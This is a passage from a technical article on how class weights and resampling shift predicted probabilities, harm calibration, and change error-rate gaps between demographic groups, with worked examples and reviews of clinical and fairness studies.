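The calibration intercept measures this error. It is the constant to add to the predicted log-odds to make them right on average, so it is 0 for a well-calibrated model and negative for one that overstates the risk. Based on the derivation above, it should be −log((1 − π)/π) after full balancing, or −2.2 at a base rate of 10%.

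van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, is the usual starting point for this question. The team trained logistic regression on simulated data with base rates of 30%, 10% and 1%, in 24 scenarios with 2,000 runs each. They balanced the classes by resampling the training data in three ways. Undersampling discards random negatives, oversampling duplicates random positives, and SMOTE creates artificial positives between existing ones.

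After balancing, the median intercepts were −0.7 or lower at a base rate of 30%, −2.1 or lower at 10% and −4.5 or lower at 1%. The formula gives −0.85, −2.2 and −4.6 for these base rates. No method systematically improved AUC, and undersampling often reduced it.

The same paper includes a test on 3,369 premenopausal women with a tumour in or near an ovary, which was malignant in about 20% of cases. AUC was between 0.79 and 0.80 for every method. At a threshold of 0.5, ordinary logistic regression had a TPR of 31% and a TNR of 96%. Balancing the data, or lowering the threshold to the base rate of 19% without balancing, gave TPRs between 69% and 75% and TNRs between 74% and 78%.

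In this test, a doctor who wanted to refer women with at least a 30% risk of cancer and trusted a balanced model's scores would have referred women with a risk as low as about 9%. The team measured the benefit of such decisions by counting true positives and subtracting a penalty for each false positive. At thresholds of 30% or more, the balanced models did worse on this measure than treating no one.

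Logistic regression is a simple model, so the result might not hold for other models. Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024), in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, simulated 18 scenarios with base rates of 50%, 20% and 2%. They combined each of six learning algorithms with each of four resampling methods and with an uncorrected control. On average, the models trained without correction were always at least as well calibrated as the corrected ones.

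Adding a constant to the log-odds afterwards fixed the intercept but often left other miscalibration. Some corrected models also gave scores that were too extreme, which a constant shift would neither cause nor fix. SMOTE adds synthetic patients to the training data, so no set of class weights is exactly equivalent to it.

*Tipping the Balance* (Koch Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test on real patients. It retrained models for ten clinical tasks, with data from 605,842 patients, on the original data and on data resampled to equal class sizes. The test data kept their original base rates. The typical change in AUC was −0.002 with oversampling, −0.004 with undersampling (not statistically significant) and −0.01 with SMOTE. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, rose by 0.029 to 0.080, so the predicted probabilities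 became less accurate.

Their results also let us check the formula on real data. The next table compares the formula's predictions with the intercepts they measured for six of their 15 models.

| Task and model | Base rate | Predicted intercept | Undersampling | Oversampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes in Pima women, logistic regression | 34.9% | −0.62 | −0.63 | −0.61 |
| Raised ketones, logistic regression | 21.6% | −1.29 | −1.38 | −1.32 |
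| Self-reported diabetes, neural network | 13.9% | −1.82 | −1.83 | −1.71 |
| Coronary artery disease, logistic regression | 11.1% | −2.08 | −2.12 | −2.08 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, XGBoost | 4.0% | −3.18 | −3.42 | −3.27 |
| Death within 48 hours, gradient boosting | 4.6% | −3.03 | −3.16 | −0.91 |

The first five rows agree closely with the prediction. In the journal version, Koch Andersen and colleagues give the same explanation, concluding that resampling mainly changed the base rate implied by the training data. The fit is looser for several of the other models. One "original" model, for cardiovascular death, had an intercept of −3.30 before any resampling, so its training procedure may have included a correction.

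None of these three studies tested class weights. They resampled the data, which matches weighting only on average, as *Horses or Zebras?* (2025), a statistician's blog post, notes for oversampling. Undersampling also trains the model on far fewer examples. The studies are therefore good evidence about the shift in the probabilities, which weights also cause, but weaker evidence about AUC, because some of the losses in AUC may come from discarding or duplicating data.

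*Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, a systematic review, describes a suicide model that gave a weight of 124/125 to people who died by suicide and 1/125 to everyone else, and points out the resulting miscalibration in the model's calibration curves. These weights turn a true risk of 1 in 125 into a score of 50%.

### When the shift is only approximate

The derivation assumes that the classifier can give each kind of example its own best score. Logistic regression can't do this when the true log-odds curve, because it fits a straight line. The line must then misfit some examples, and the weights affect which ones. Larger weights on positives make the line fit better where positives are common, which changes its slope as well as its height and may change the order in which it ranks some examples.

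Regularisation has a similar effect. It penalises large parameters, which pulls the scores towards each other, and the weights change how much the loss on each class counts relative to the penalty.

The shift can be smaller or absent in models that fit their training data very closely. A decision tree sorts examples into small sets, called leaves, and scores each leaf by its weighted share of positives. In a leaf with 2 positives and 18 negatives, a weight ratio of 9 raises the score from 10% to 50%, as the formula predicts. But if a leaf contains only negatives, its score is 0 with any weights. This probably explains why oversampling moved the intercept much less than undersampling did in the last row of the table, since boosted trees can easily isolate duplicates of a positive. The effect of the weights can also disappear in large neural networks that fit every training example perfectly.

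With little data, extreme weights can also damage the ranking. In *Bayesian Sampling Bias Correction*, Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2020) trained networks on 1,407 image patches of lung nodules, 342 of them malignant. They drew balanced minibatches and used weights to imitate a chosen base rate. At a base rate of 30%, the weights worked well. At 0.1%, malignant nodules had almost no weight in the loss, and TPR fell to 0%. A shift in the log-odds could explain that, but AUC also fell considerably, which a shift can't cause. The network had in effect stopped learning from the malignant nodules. These weights favoured the negatives, but very large weights on a few positives similarly waste most of the information in the negatives.

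### A screening study that seems to contradict the theory

Deshmukh, Mahajan and Wani (2026), in *Machine learning based multimodel prediction of poor wellbeing, generalized anxiety disorder*, surveyed 1,600 adults in informal settlements in Pune, India. They trained LightGBM, another method based on many decision trees, to detect poor wellbeing, anxiety and insomnia, with and without full class weights. They tested both versions on 320 people:

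| Outcome | TPR, unweighted → weighted | TNR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor wellbeing | 97.7% → 95.5% | 83.0% → 89.9% | 85.0% → 90.6% |
| Anxiety | 94.7% → 91.2% | 90.5% → 92.4% | 91.2% → 92.2% |
| Insomnia | 93.9% → 93.9% | 94.1% → 91.3% | 94.1% → 91.9% |

For the first two outcomes, the weights lowered TPR and raised TNR and accuracy, the opposite of their effect in the worked example. For insomnia, they lowered TNR without raising TPR. Deshmukh and colleagues conclude that weighting is useful for their rarer outcomes and harmful for insomnia, which affected 20.6% of the sample.

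The likely reason for the odd pattern is that the threshold wasn't 0.5. The team chose a new one for each model, aiming for the highest sum of TPR and TNR. That sum is also what full weights maximise at a threshold of 0.5, so choosing the threshold this way should cancel most of the effect of the weights. Converting the weighted thresholds back to the unweighted scale shows how far it did:

| Outcome | Threshold, unweighted model | Threshold, weighted model | The same on the unweighted scale |
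|---|---|---|---|
| Poor wellbeing | 0.065 | 0.327 | 0.072 |
| Anxiety | 0.125 | 0.380 | 0.117 |
| Insomnia | 0.153 | 0.214 | 0.066 |

For poor wellbeing and anxiety, the new thresholds cancelled the shift almost completely. The remaining differences come from slightly different sets of trees and imprecisely chosen thresholds. The test set had only 44 people with poor wellbeing, and the drop in TPR corresponds to one person. For insomnia, the new threshold cancelled only part of the shift. The weighted model's effective threshold was less than half the previous one, so the theory predicts a lower TNR.

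AUC changed by at most 0.002 for all three outcomes, so there is little sign that the weights helped the model learn. Changing the threshold alone also had a large effect. In a separate, unweighted analysis of poor wellbeing, raising the threshold from 0.075 to 0.15 increased TNR from 89.1% to 92.8% and accuracy from 89.9% to 92.3%, while TPR fell from 94.5% to 89.0%.

### Moving the threshold instead

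If weights mostly act like a lower threshold, it is simpler to train without them and lower the threshold. The probabilities stay usable, and a hospital that can handle more false alarms can lower the threshold further without retraining. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* made the related argument early on that changing the balance of training examples has little effect on the classifiers that some standard methods produce.

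Choosing a separate threshold also requires deciding how bad each kind of error is. If the probabilities are correct, a threshold of 0.1 is right when missing a positive is 9 times as bad as a false alarm. Full inverse-frequency weights set this ratio from the base rate alone, so a missed case counts 9 times as much as a false alarm at a base rate of 10% and 99 times as much at 1%, even if the disease and the treatment are the same. This is rarely justified unless the goal is balanced accuracy.

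Lowering the threshold to the base rate works only if the unweighted scores are well calibrated. Otherwise, the threshold is better chosen on held-out data with enough positives to make the choice stable. Subtracting log(w₁/w₀) from the log-odds of an existing weighted model may restore the probabilities. *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance* tested a similar correction on models trained on artificially balanced data, and the corrected models generally did better.

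The best argument for weighting is that a threshold can only use what the model has learned. *Cost-Sensitive Learning*, a chapter of an online textbook, warns that a model trained on imbalanced data may use almost none of its capacity for the rare class, so that even a perfectly chosen threshold is applied to poor probabilities. This is plausible for neural networks, which often learn the common class first, and the AUC gains for rare diseases in the *ChestX-ray8* experiments are consistent with it. Carriero and colleagues also found that at a base rate of 2%, every correction improved AUC for random forests and support vector machines but lowered it for XGBoost. Koch Andersen and colleagues found one clear gain, in a random forest for low blood sugar in intensive care. Undersampling raised its AUC from 0.88 to 0.91 but worsened its Brier score from 0.016 to 0.118.

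Autor and colleagues tested the argument directly, using class weights and chest X-rays from the same source as *ChestX-ray8*. They trained one set of networks with weights and another without, then applied the weights to the unweighted networks' predictions using the formula for the best weighted score. They judged both sets by the weighted loss, which the weighted networks had been trained to minimise. With pneumonia weighted 99 to 1, the average loss over five runs was 0.805 for the weighted networks and 0.749 for the adjusted unweighted ones. With inverse-frequency weights, the losses were 0.723 for the weighted networks and 0.696 for the adjusted unweighted ones, and a measure proportional to balanced accuracy was slightly higher for the networks trained without weights (0.130 against 0.125).

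Autor and colleagues' explanation is that heavy weights push the best score for the favoured class close to 1 for most images, so learning to tell the images apart reduces the loss very little. However, by the same calculation, weights make learning reduce the loss more when the true probabilities are extreme. They therefore acknowledge that weighted training could be better on tasks where the first stages of learning are easy.

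These results are hard to reconcile with the large gains reported in 2017, but the experiments used different networks, losses and measures. Autor and colleagues repeated each experiment five times, while the *ChestX-ray8* paper reports a single figure per disease. The newer result therefore deserves more trust, but it covers only a few tasks, and weights may help more in others.

The unweighted model with an adjusted threshold is therefore the right baseline for judging class weights. In the worked example, the weighted classifier has a TPR and TNR of 84% at a threshold of 0.5, and the unweighted classifier matches both when its threshold is lowered. Comparing the two at 0.5 exaggerates the benefit of the weights, because the unweighted classifier's TPR is only 46% there. Weights have improved what a model learned only if TPR is higher at the same TNR, on held-out data and over several training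 runs.

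## When the same shift narrows, widens or preserves a gap between groups

If class weights add exactly log(w₁/w₀) to everyone's log-odds, whatever their group, two people with the same unweighted score also have the same weighted score. The gap between the groups' error rates usually still changes, because the groups have different shares of their members just below the old threshold. Depending on those shares, the same weights can narrow the TPR gap, widen it or leave it almost unchanged.

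### Groups with different base rates

Suppose groups A and B are the same size, and 20% of A and 5% of B are positive. In both groups, the measurement is distributed as in the earlier protein example, with mean 0 among negatives and 2 among positives. The model has the group as an input.

By Bayes' rule, a person's odds of being positive equal their group's odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as common their measurement is among positives as among negatives. The group odds are 1 to 4 in A and 1 to 19 in B. An unweighted model therefore predicts positive when the likelihood ratio is at least 4 in A and 19 in B, so the evidence must be 4.75 times as strong for someone in B.

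The base rate across both groups is 12.5%, so full class weights count a positive 7 times as much as a negative. This divides both cut-offs by 7, to 0.57 in A and 2.71 in B. B's cut-off is still 4.75 times A's, and no choice of class weights can change that ratio.

| Weight ratio | TPR, A | TPR, B | TPR gap | TNR, A | TNR, B | TNR gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unweighted) | 62% | 32% | 30 points | 95% | 99% | 4 points | 92% |
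| 7 (full) | 90% | 69% | 21 points | 76% | 93% | 17 points | 86% |
| 49 | 99% | 93% | 6 points | 40% | 70% | 30 points | 61% |

Full weights narrow the TPR gap by 9 points and widen the TNR gap by 13. Among 1,000 people from each group, the classifier correctly identifies 56 more of A's 200 positives and 19 more of B's 50, but it also produces 152 more false positives in A and 57 more in B. Whether this looks like an improvement depends on which gap is measured, and the average of the two rises from 17 to 19 points. Much larger weights nearly close the TPR gap, but only because the classifier then predicts positive for most of group A.

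The TPR gap doesn't always narrow, even with this structure. If the base rates are a tenth as large, 2% and 0.5%, the unweighted TPRs are 17% and 5%, a gap of 12 points. The full weight ratio, now 79, raises the TPRs to 89% and 70%, a gap of 19 points. The square root of that ratio, 8.9, gives TPRs of 56% and 29%, a gap of 27 points. Softer weights therefore produce a larger TPR gap here than either full weights or none, though they are often the better choice for other reasons.

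A small gap can therefore mean that the classifier detects almost no positives in either group. Ma and colleagues saw this in a simulation with logistic regression. They trained on 3,000 people from each group, kept half of group A positive, and reduced the number of positives in group B from 1,500 to 30. The unweighted model's TPR gap grew at first, then shrank under extreme imbalance as both groups' TPRs fell.

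Base rates can matter even when the group is not an input to the model. *Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty* (Reich, 2021) used a US survey to predict who would pay their rent, mortgage and utilities two years later, based on total assets, total debt and monthly income. People with at most a high school degree had a lower TPR and a lower false positive rate than people with more education. The model was not given education, but the financial variables differ between the two groups.

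Reich explains the gap by uncertainty. If the score is the best available estimate of someone's ability to repay, its expected value for a person with true ability a is

(1 − γ) × (mean ability in the group) + γ × a

where γ is the share of the variation in ability that the score captures. Take γ = 0.5 and two people whose true ability is 1, from groups with means of 0 and −1. Their expected scores are 0.5 and 0, although they are equally able to repay. In this model the effect is most pronounced when the lender accepts only the highest scores, which fits the first example above, where lowering the cut-offs narrows the TPR gap. At extreme cut-offs, however, both TPRs approach zero and the absolute gap has to shrink again.

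Reich also proves that the group with the lower base rate can have a TPR at least as high as the other's only if its share of the positive predictions exceeds its share of the actual positives or its predictions are more accurate. In the example with base rates of 20% and 5%, B has 20% of the actual positives. It receives 12% of the positive predictions without weights and 21% with full weights. B therefore just meets the first condition with full weights, but its TPR is still 21 points lower than A's because meeting the condition doesn't guarantee an equal or higher TPR.

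Researchers dispute whether a gap of this kind is a fault in the classifier. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, point out that even a model with perfectly accurate risk estimates has different error rates in two groups if their distributions of risk differ. They call this the problem of infra-marginality and prefer to apply one threshold to everyone, so that people with the same risk receive the same decision. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) similarly argues that, at one threshold, the group with the higher base rate has the higher false positive rate, and that removing this difference requires a relatively lower threshold for the other group. This pattern is common but has exceptions, since a group whose scores are nearly all close to 0 or 1 has few false positives at any base rate.

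Class weights don't settle this dispute. They keep one threshold for everyone, so they can't equalise the rates in the way these critics object to. Weights based on both group and label can remove the factor of 4.75. But in Ionescu and colleagues' simulations where a minority had the higher base rate, about three-quarters of the reduction in the TPR gap came from missing more of that minority's positives.

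### Positives that are harder to recognise in one group

Now suppose both groups have the same base rate, but the measurement averages 2 among A's positives and only 1.2 among B's, for example because the illness raises the protein level less in B. Negatives still average 0 in both groups. The model doesn't have the group as an input, so it applies one threshold to everyone.

The TNR is then the same in both groups at any threshold. The TPR gap depends on where the threshold is:

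| Threshold on the measurement | TPR, A | TPR, B | TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 15.9% | 3.6% | 12.3 points |
| 2.1 | 46.0% | 18.4% | 27.6 points |
| 1.6 | 65.5% | 34.5% | 31.1 points |
| 1.0 | 84.1% | 57.9% | 26.2 points |
| 0.5 | 93.3% | 75.8% | 17.5 points |

The TPR gap is widest at a threshold of 1.6, midway between the two groups' averages. It is small at very high thresholds, where the classifier misses nearly all positives in both groups, and at very low ones, where it finds nearly all of them. Lowering the threshold from 3.0 to 1.6 widens the gap from 12 to 31 points, because most of the newly detected positives are in A. Lowering it from 2.1 to 1.0 changes the gap by less than 2 points, although both TPRs rise by about 40 points. Lowering it from 1.6 to 0.5 narrows the gap from 31 to 18 points.

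The base rate determines an unweighted model's threshold. With equal-sized groups, base rates of about 3%, 12% and 23% correspond to thresholds of 3.0, 2.1 and 1.6. Full class weights move all three thresholds to about 0.8, where the TPR gap is 23 points. This nearly doubles the gap when the base rate is 3% and reduces it when the base rate is 12% or 23%. The risk that weights will widen a TPR gap is therefore greater for rarer labels, and people use weights most often when labels are rare.

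The results are different if the model has the group as an input. The model can then learn that the measurement is less informative in B, so it gives B's members less extreme scores and rarely predicts positive for them. At a base rate of 12.5%, the unweighted TPRs are 51% in A and 15% in B. Full weights raise them to 84% and 73%, which narrows the gap from 36 to 12 points. But the TNRs, which were about 1 point apart without weights, fall to 84% in A and 73% in B, so B now has the lower rate on both.

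### Counting the positives that change sides

One calculation covers all these examples. The weights turn a negative prediction into a positive one for everyone whose unweighted score lies between the equivalent threshold, w₀/(w₀ + w₁), and 0.5. For full weights, that band runs from the base rate to 0.5. A group's TPR rises by the share of its positives in the band, so if A has the higher TPR,

new TPR gap = old TPR gap + (share of A's positives in the band) − (share of B's positives in the band)

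The TPR gap shrinks only if the group with the lower TPR has the larger share of its positives in the band. The two examples with different base rates come out like this:

| Base rates | Group | Positives scored 0.5 or more | Positives in the band | Positives below the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 5% | A | 62% | 28% | 10% |
| 20% and 5% | B | 32% | 37% | 31% |
| 2% and 0.5% | A | 17% | 72% | 11% |
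| 2% and 0.5% | B | 5% | 65% | 30% |

In the first pair, B gains 37 points and A gains 28, so the gap shrinks. In the second pair, A gains more than B, so the gap grows. B has more undetected positives in both pairs, but many of them have such low scores that they remain undetected after weighting.

The comparison has to use shares of each group, not numbers of people. A large enough difference between the shares can reverse the gap. If B's share exceeds A's by more than twice the old gap, B ends up ahead by more than it was behind.

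By the same calculation, each group's TNR falls by the share of its negatives in the band. In the example with base rates of 20% and 5%, the band contains 19% of A's negatives and 6% of B's, so A's TNR falls further behind B's.

Ma and colleagues use the same identity to prove that balancing the training data narrows a TPR gap if the data satisfy a condition they call "boundary dominance". This means that the disadvantaged group's share of the positives just below the old boundary, in the band they call the flip region, exceeds its share of all positives. Where the condition fails, the theorem does not apply, and the identity allows the gap to widen.

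Papers often report rates but not scores. The sum of the two groups' TPRs is then a rough guide to whether lowering the threshold will widen or narrow the gap, if the scores of both groups' positives follow bell curves of equal width. The gap is widest when the TPRs add up to 100%. Lowering the threshold widens the gap at first if the sum is below 100%, and narrows it if the sum is above. TPRs of 65% and 40% are just past the widest point, while TPRs of 17% and 5% are far short of it. Real scores may have different shapes, so counting from the actual scores is more reliable.

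A similar effect occurs with classifiers that decline to answer unless their confidence exceeds a threshold. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that raising the threshold generally improves average accuracy but can widen the accuracy gap between groups. The outcome depends on how each group's examples are distributed by confidence and correctness, much as the effect of class weights depends on how each group's positives are distributed by score.

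A gap can also stay the same if the classes are already balanced. *Optimising Equal Opportunity Fairness in Model Training* includes an experiment on 100,000 tweets, half happy and half sad, with half in African American English and half in Standard American English. Happy tweets made up 80% of the African American English tweets and 20% of the Standard American English tweets. Class weights for these data all equal 1, so the shift is zero. Unweighted training produced a TPR gap of 40.2 points, averaged over the two labels by root mean square, and class weights would not have changed it. Weights based on both group and label reduced it to 14.7 points.

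A gap of zero can also stay zero under any shift. Hardt and colleagues note that if the score is independent of the group given the true label, the groups have equal TPR and TNR at every threshold. But a zero gap at 0.5 doesn't guarantee a zero gap at other thresholds, since the two groups' scores just below 0.5 may be distributed differently.

### What to look for in the validation scores

The prediction requires an unweighted model's scores on held-out data, along with each person's true label and group. The simplest method is to lower the threshold from 0.5 to w₀/(w₀ + w₁) and recompute the four rates, which gives the same answer as counting the people in the band. If the unweighted scores are poorly calibrated, the weighted model's effective threshold may differ somewhat from this value, so it is worth trying a few thresholds near it.

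The scores also help to show where the gap comes from. The most useful comparison is between the groups' ROC curves, which plot TPR against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. These signs separate the two simple cases, where B is the group with the lower TPR:

| | B has a lower base rate | B's positives are harder to recognise |
|---|---|---|
| Share of positives | Lower in B | About the same |
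| TNR at a threshold of 0.5 | Higher in B | About the same |
| Scores of negatives | Lower in B | About the same |
| ROC curves | The same curve, with the groups at different points on it | B's curve is lower |
| AUC in the examples | 0.92 in both groups | 0.92 in A, 0.80 in B |

If the groups' curves coincide, or are "matching" in Hardt and colleagues' terminology, separate thresholds can give both groups the same TPR and TNR, but a common shift moves both groups along the curve and usually leaves them at different points. Where B's curve is lower, simple thresholds can't make both rates equal unless the classifier deliberately makes worse predictions for A.

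Many real datasets have both problems. Hardt and colleagues examined 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, with people who didn't default as the positive class. At a single threshold of 620, black non-defaulters were much less likely to qualify for a loan than white or Asian non-defaulters. The ROC curves also showed that the score was most accurate for white people. Lowering the threshold would let more people in every group qualify, but it wouldn't make the score more accurate for any group.

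Whether the TPR gap will narrow still depends on the share of each group's positives in the band. The best-fitting column of the table doesn't settle this, because both columns include examples where the gap widens. Estimates of these shares can be imprecise. If B has 50 positives in the validation data and 37% of them are in the band, the 95% margin of error on that share is about 13 points, more than the 9-point difference that narrowed the gap in the example.

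Scores alone can't establish whether the gap is unfair. Hardt and colleagues constructed two situations with the same joint distribution of label, group and score. In one, the score is adjusted according to the person's group, and in the other it depends only on a variable such as income that directly predicts repayment. No test that uses only label, group and score can distinguish the two situations, so judging whether the gap is unfair requires knowing what the features are and how they were collected.

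### Gaps that no shift removes

*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018) divides the difference in error between groups into bias, variance and noise. Bias is error from a type of model that can't fit both groups well, variance is error that depends on which examples are in the training data, and noise is the error that even the best possible classifier would make with the available features. If noise differs between the groups, no model can equalise their expected errors without more information or extra bias or variance. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) adds that noise comes from the data, not the learning process, and that experiments usually can't measure it directly because nobody knows the best possible classifier. Class weights may shift errors from positives to negatives, but they can't supply information that the features lack.

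Wrong labels can create a measured gap even when the classifier works equally well in both groups. Suppose 30% of the people in B with a positive label are really negative, and all the labels in A are right. In the protein example with a 10% base rate, the unweighted classifier detects 46% of true positives and wrongly flags 2% of negatives. B's measured TPR is then 0.7 × 46% + 0.3 × 2% = 33%, which is 13 points below A's. Full weights widen the gap to 20 points, with a measured TPR of 84% in A and 64% in B. This assumes the wrong labels don't affect training.

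More generally, the false gap equals the share of wrong positive labels multiplied by (TPR + TNR − 1), so it is largest when balanced accuracy is highest. Full weights are meant to maximize balanced accuracy, and they can widen the measured gap by making the classifier better at separating actual positives from actual negatives.

Missing positive labels cause a different problem. In Ionescu and colleagues' example of postpartum depression, women from racial and ethnic minorities are less likely to be screened or treated, so their recorded base rate may be lower than the true one. A model trained on those records would then learn to give them lower scores. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe the reverse problem in criminal justice, where police arrest black and white people at different rates for the same minor offences, so predictions of future arrest can overstate the risk for minorities. In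 both cases the test labels have the same error as the training labels, so even a measured gap of zero would be weak evidence that the classifier treats the groups equally.

A feature can also relate to the label differently in each group. COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. In data from Broward County, Florida, Corbett-Davies and Goel found that fewer than 50% of women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men with that score. Women with a score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5. Adding a constant to every score would preserve this difference. Including sex as a feature or fitting a separate model for each sex could correct it if the labels are accurate.

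When the features are less informative for one group, better measurements are the more direct remedy. Reich proposes collecting more data on the group with the lower base rate, so that a lender can identify more of the group's creditworthy members without lowering the standard for everyone. This could raise TPR without the extra false positives that class weights cause, but the lender would have to find informative data that it can legitimately use.

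Even giving every combination of group and label the same total weight may leave most of a gap in place. Ma and colleagues tried this in a simulation with 2,000 positives and 3,000 negatives in group A, and 1,000 positives and 3,000 negatives in group B. The TPR gap fell only from 28.0 to 23.6 points on average over 200 runs. They explain that equal weights don't change how the features are distributed among each group's positives, so a single decision boundary can still misclassify a larger share of positives in one group than in the other.

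A model may fit a group poorly when it has very few examples from that group. Weights make those examples count for more but don't add new ones, and the result depends heavily on which people were in the sample. Ma and colleagues found a similar limit with synthetic data, which gave unstable results when the smallest cells had only a few dozen real examples. With so few positives, the group's TPR may be too uncertain to tell whether the gap has changed.

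## Experiments that measured gaps between demographic groups

Few experiments have changed the balance between labels and then measured errors separately by race, sex or age. The most direct ones date from 2020 to 2022. In most of them, at least one gap widened when the label was correlated with the group. These experiments also resampled the data or changed the loss in other ways, so they are weaker evidence about class weights alone. Studies from 2025 and 2026 provide more evidence about where the gaps arise, but most of them balance groups instead of labels or don't report TPR and TNR by group.

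### Tweets by race and biographies by gender

Subramanian and colleagues came closest to a direct test in 2021. In one task, a network predicted whether a tweet was labeled happy or sad, based on the emoji its author had used, and the data listed each author's race as Black or White. In the other, a network distinguished surgeons from nurses using their online biographies, and the data listed each person's gender.

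The paper's fairness measure, GAP, is the average of the TPR gap and the TNR gap. The paper reports 1 − GAP, so 1 means no difference and 0.70 means an average difference of 30 percentage points. It measures performance with an F-score averaged over both classes, so the rare class counts as much as the common one. The F-score for a class is the harmonic mean of recall (the share of the class's examples that the model finds) and precision (the share of the model's predictions of that class that are right).

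The figures in their tables come from class weights combined with a margin loss called LDAM. For two classes, this loss is

−log( e^(z_y − Δ_y) / (e^(z_y − Δ_y) + e^(z_other)) ), where Δ_y = C / n_y^(1/4)

Here z_y is the network's raw output for the correct label, z_other is its output for the other label, n_y is the number of training examples with label y, and C is a constant to tune. Because Δ_y is subtracted from z_y during training, z_y must exceed z_other by more to reach the same loss. Δ_y is larger for rarer labels. With 900 happy tweets and 100 sad ones, it is 9^(1/4) ≈ 1.7 times as large for the sad ones. Class weights then multiply the loss as usual.

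In the main experiment, Black authors wrote 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones. The team kept these shares fixed and varied how common happy tweets were. Happy is the positive label but also the more common one, so the class weights are larger for sad tweets.

| Happy tweets | F-score, unweighted | F-score, margin loss and class weights | 1 − GAP, unweighted | 1 − GAP, margin loss and class weights |
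|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.62 |

At 90% happy tweets, the weighted network scored 5 points higher on F-score, but the average gap grew from 30 to 38 points. The differences of 2 and 3 points in the other rows are small enough to be due to chance. The team's selection method strengthens this result. For each method, they chose the version with the smallest gap among those that matched a comparison method's F-score, so the larger gap didn't come from picking an unusually unfair weighted network.

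The correlation between race and label explains most of the pattern. When 90% of the tweets are happy, 1,000 training tweets include 720 happy and 20 sad ones by Black authors, and 180 happy and 80 sad ones by White authors. The network's only input is the text, which contains clues to the author's race. If the network could infer race perfectly, it would start from odds of 36 to 1 that a Black author's tweet is happy and 2.25 to 1 that a White author's is, so it would lean towards "happy" for both groups. Full class weights divide both odds by 9, to 4 to 1 for Black authors and 1 to 4 for White authors. The network would then lean towards "happy" for Black authors and "sad" for White authors.

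The weighted odds are also 4 to 1 and 1 to 4 when 70% or 80% of the tweets are happy, because the weights cancel the class imbalance and leave the correlation unchanged. The gap should therefore be about the same in all three weighted rows as for an unweighted network trained on equal numbers of happy and sad tweets. In another experiment with the same correlation, Subramanian and colleagues trained such a network, and its 1 − GAP was 0.61. In the weighted rows, 1 − GAP is between 0.60 and 0.62.

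Without weights, the gap shrank as happy tweets became more common, probably because the network predicted "happy" for most tweets by either group. The weights made it better at recognising sad tweets, but they also removed the bias towards "happy" in both groups' predictions that had been keeping the gap small. *FairBalance* (2021) argues that equalized odds requires the same weighted class balance in every group, and class weights can't provide that when the groups' base rates differ.

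The unweighted network had neither the class weights nor the margin loss, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the weights. The choice of weights also appears to matter. When the team kept the margin loss but based the weights on race and label together, 1 − GAP at 90% happy tweets was 0.84, with an F-score of 0.75.

Subramanian and colleagues report results for plain class weights, without the margin loss, only in graphs, with no exact figures. They describe plain class weights and most other methods for class imbalance as highly biased when both the class imbalance and the correlation were large (90% or 95% of tweets happy, with Black authors writing 90% or 95% of the happy ones).

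The classes are less imbalanced in the biographies. Surgeons made up 59% of them, so full weights count a nurse only 1.4 times as much as a surgeon. Gender was strongly correlated with the label: 90% of the surgeons were men and 90% of the nurses were women. The least fair methods were the margin loss, both with and without class weights, and focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the model already classifies well. The paper doesn't name plain class weights among the worst methods on this task, so the margin loss may cause some of the unfairness that readers of the tables would attribute to the weights.

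### Income, reoffending and credit

Other studies from this period balanced the labels by resampling, which on average has the same effect as class weighting. *Fair class balancing* (Yan, Kao and Ferrara, 2020) reported that common balancing techniques increased unfairness on real data, and proposed a method that balances classes without using sensitive attributes such as race.

Chakraborty, Majumder and Menzies (2021), in *Bias in Machine Learning Software*, give figures for the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict which people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000. They trained logistic regression on the original data and on four balanced versions:

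| Balancing | TPR | False positive rate | Accuracy | TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 7% | 83% | 24 points |
| Random undersampling | 74% | 23% | 76% | 36 points |
| Random oversampling | 74% | 24% | 75% | 34 points |
| SMOTE | 70% | 25% | 70% | 37 points |
| K-means SMOTE (a variant) | 73% | 24% | 74% | 35 points |

TPR rose by about 30 points, accuracy fell by 7 to 13 points, and the TPR gap grew by 10 to 13 points. It is unclear from the table whether the groups are sexes or races. If they are sexes, the first row implies a TPR of about 45% for men and 21% for women, given that 86% of the high earners are men. The two rates add up to less than 100%, so by the rough rule for bell-shaped scores, lowering the threshold should widen the gap at first.

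Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that all four methods damaged fairness, but in their table the average odds difference fell from 0.12 to between 0.08 and 0.09 for every method except SMOTE. This measure averages the signed differences in TPR and false positive rate, so it can fall because the two differences partly cancel.

Dablain, Krawczyk and Chawla (2022), in *Towards A Holistic View of Bias in Machine Learning*, measured both gaps between men and women. They compared unbalanced training with SMOTE on Adult, on COMPAS records of reoffending within two years, and on a German dataset of good and bad credit. An SVM is a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier. The TPR gaps come from a column headed "Equal Odds", because its values are consistent with the other columns only if they are TPR gaps.

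| Data and model | Balanced accuracy | TPR gap, points | TNR gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, SVM | 70.5% → 80.4% | 31.1 → 32.6 | 6.7 → 29.3 |
| Adult, logistic regression | 67.7% → 76.0% | 31.9 → 27.0 | 7.3 → 37.8 |
| COMPAS, SVM | 66.4% → 67.0% | 25.0 → 25.2 | 15.4 → 18.4 |
| German credit, SVM | 64.9% → 70.6% | 7.5 → 2.5 | 13.6 → 8.1 |

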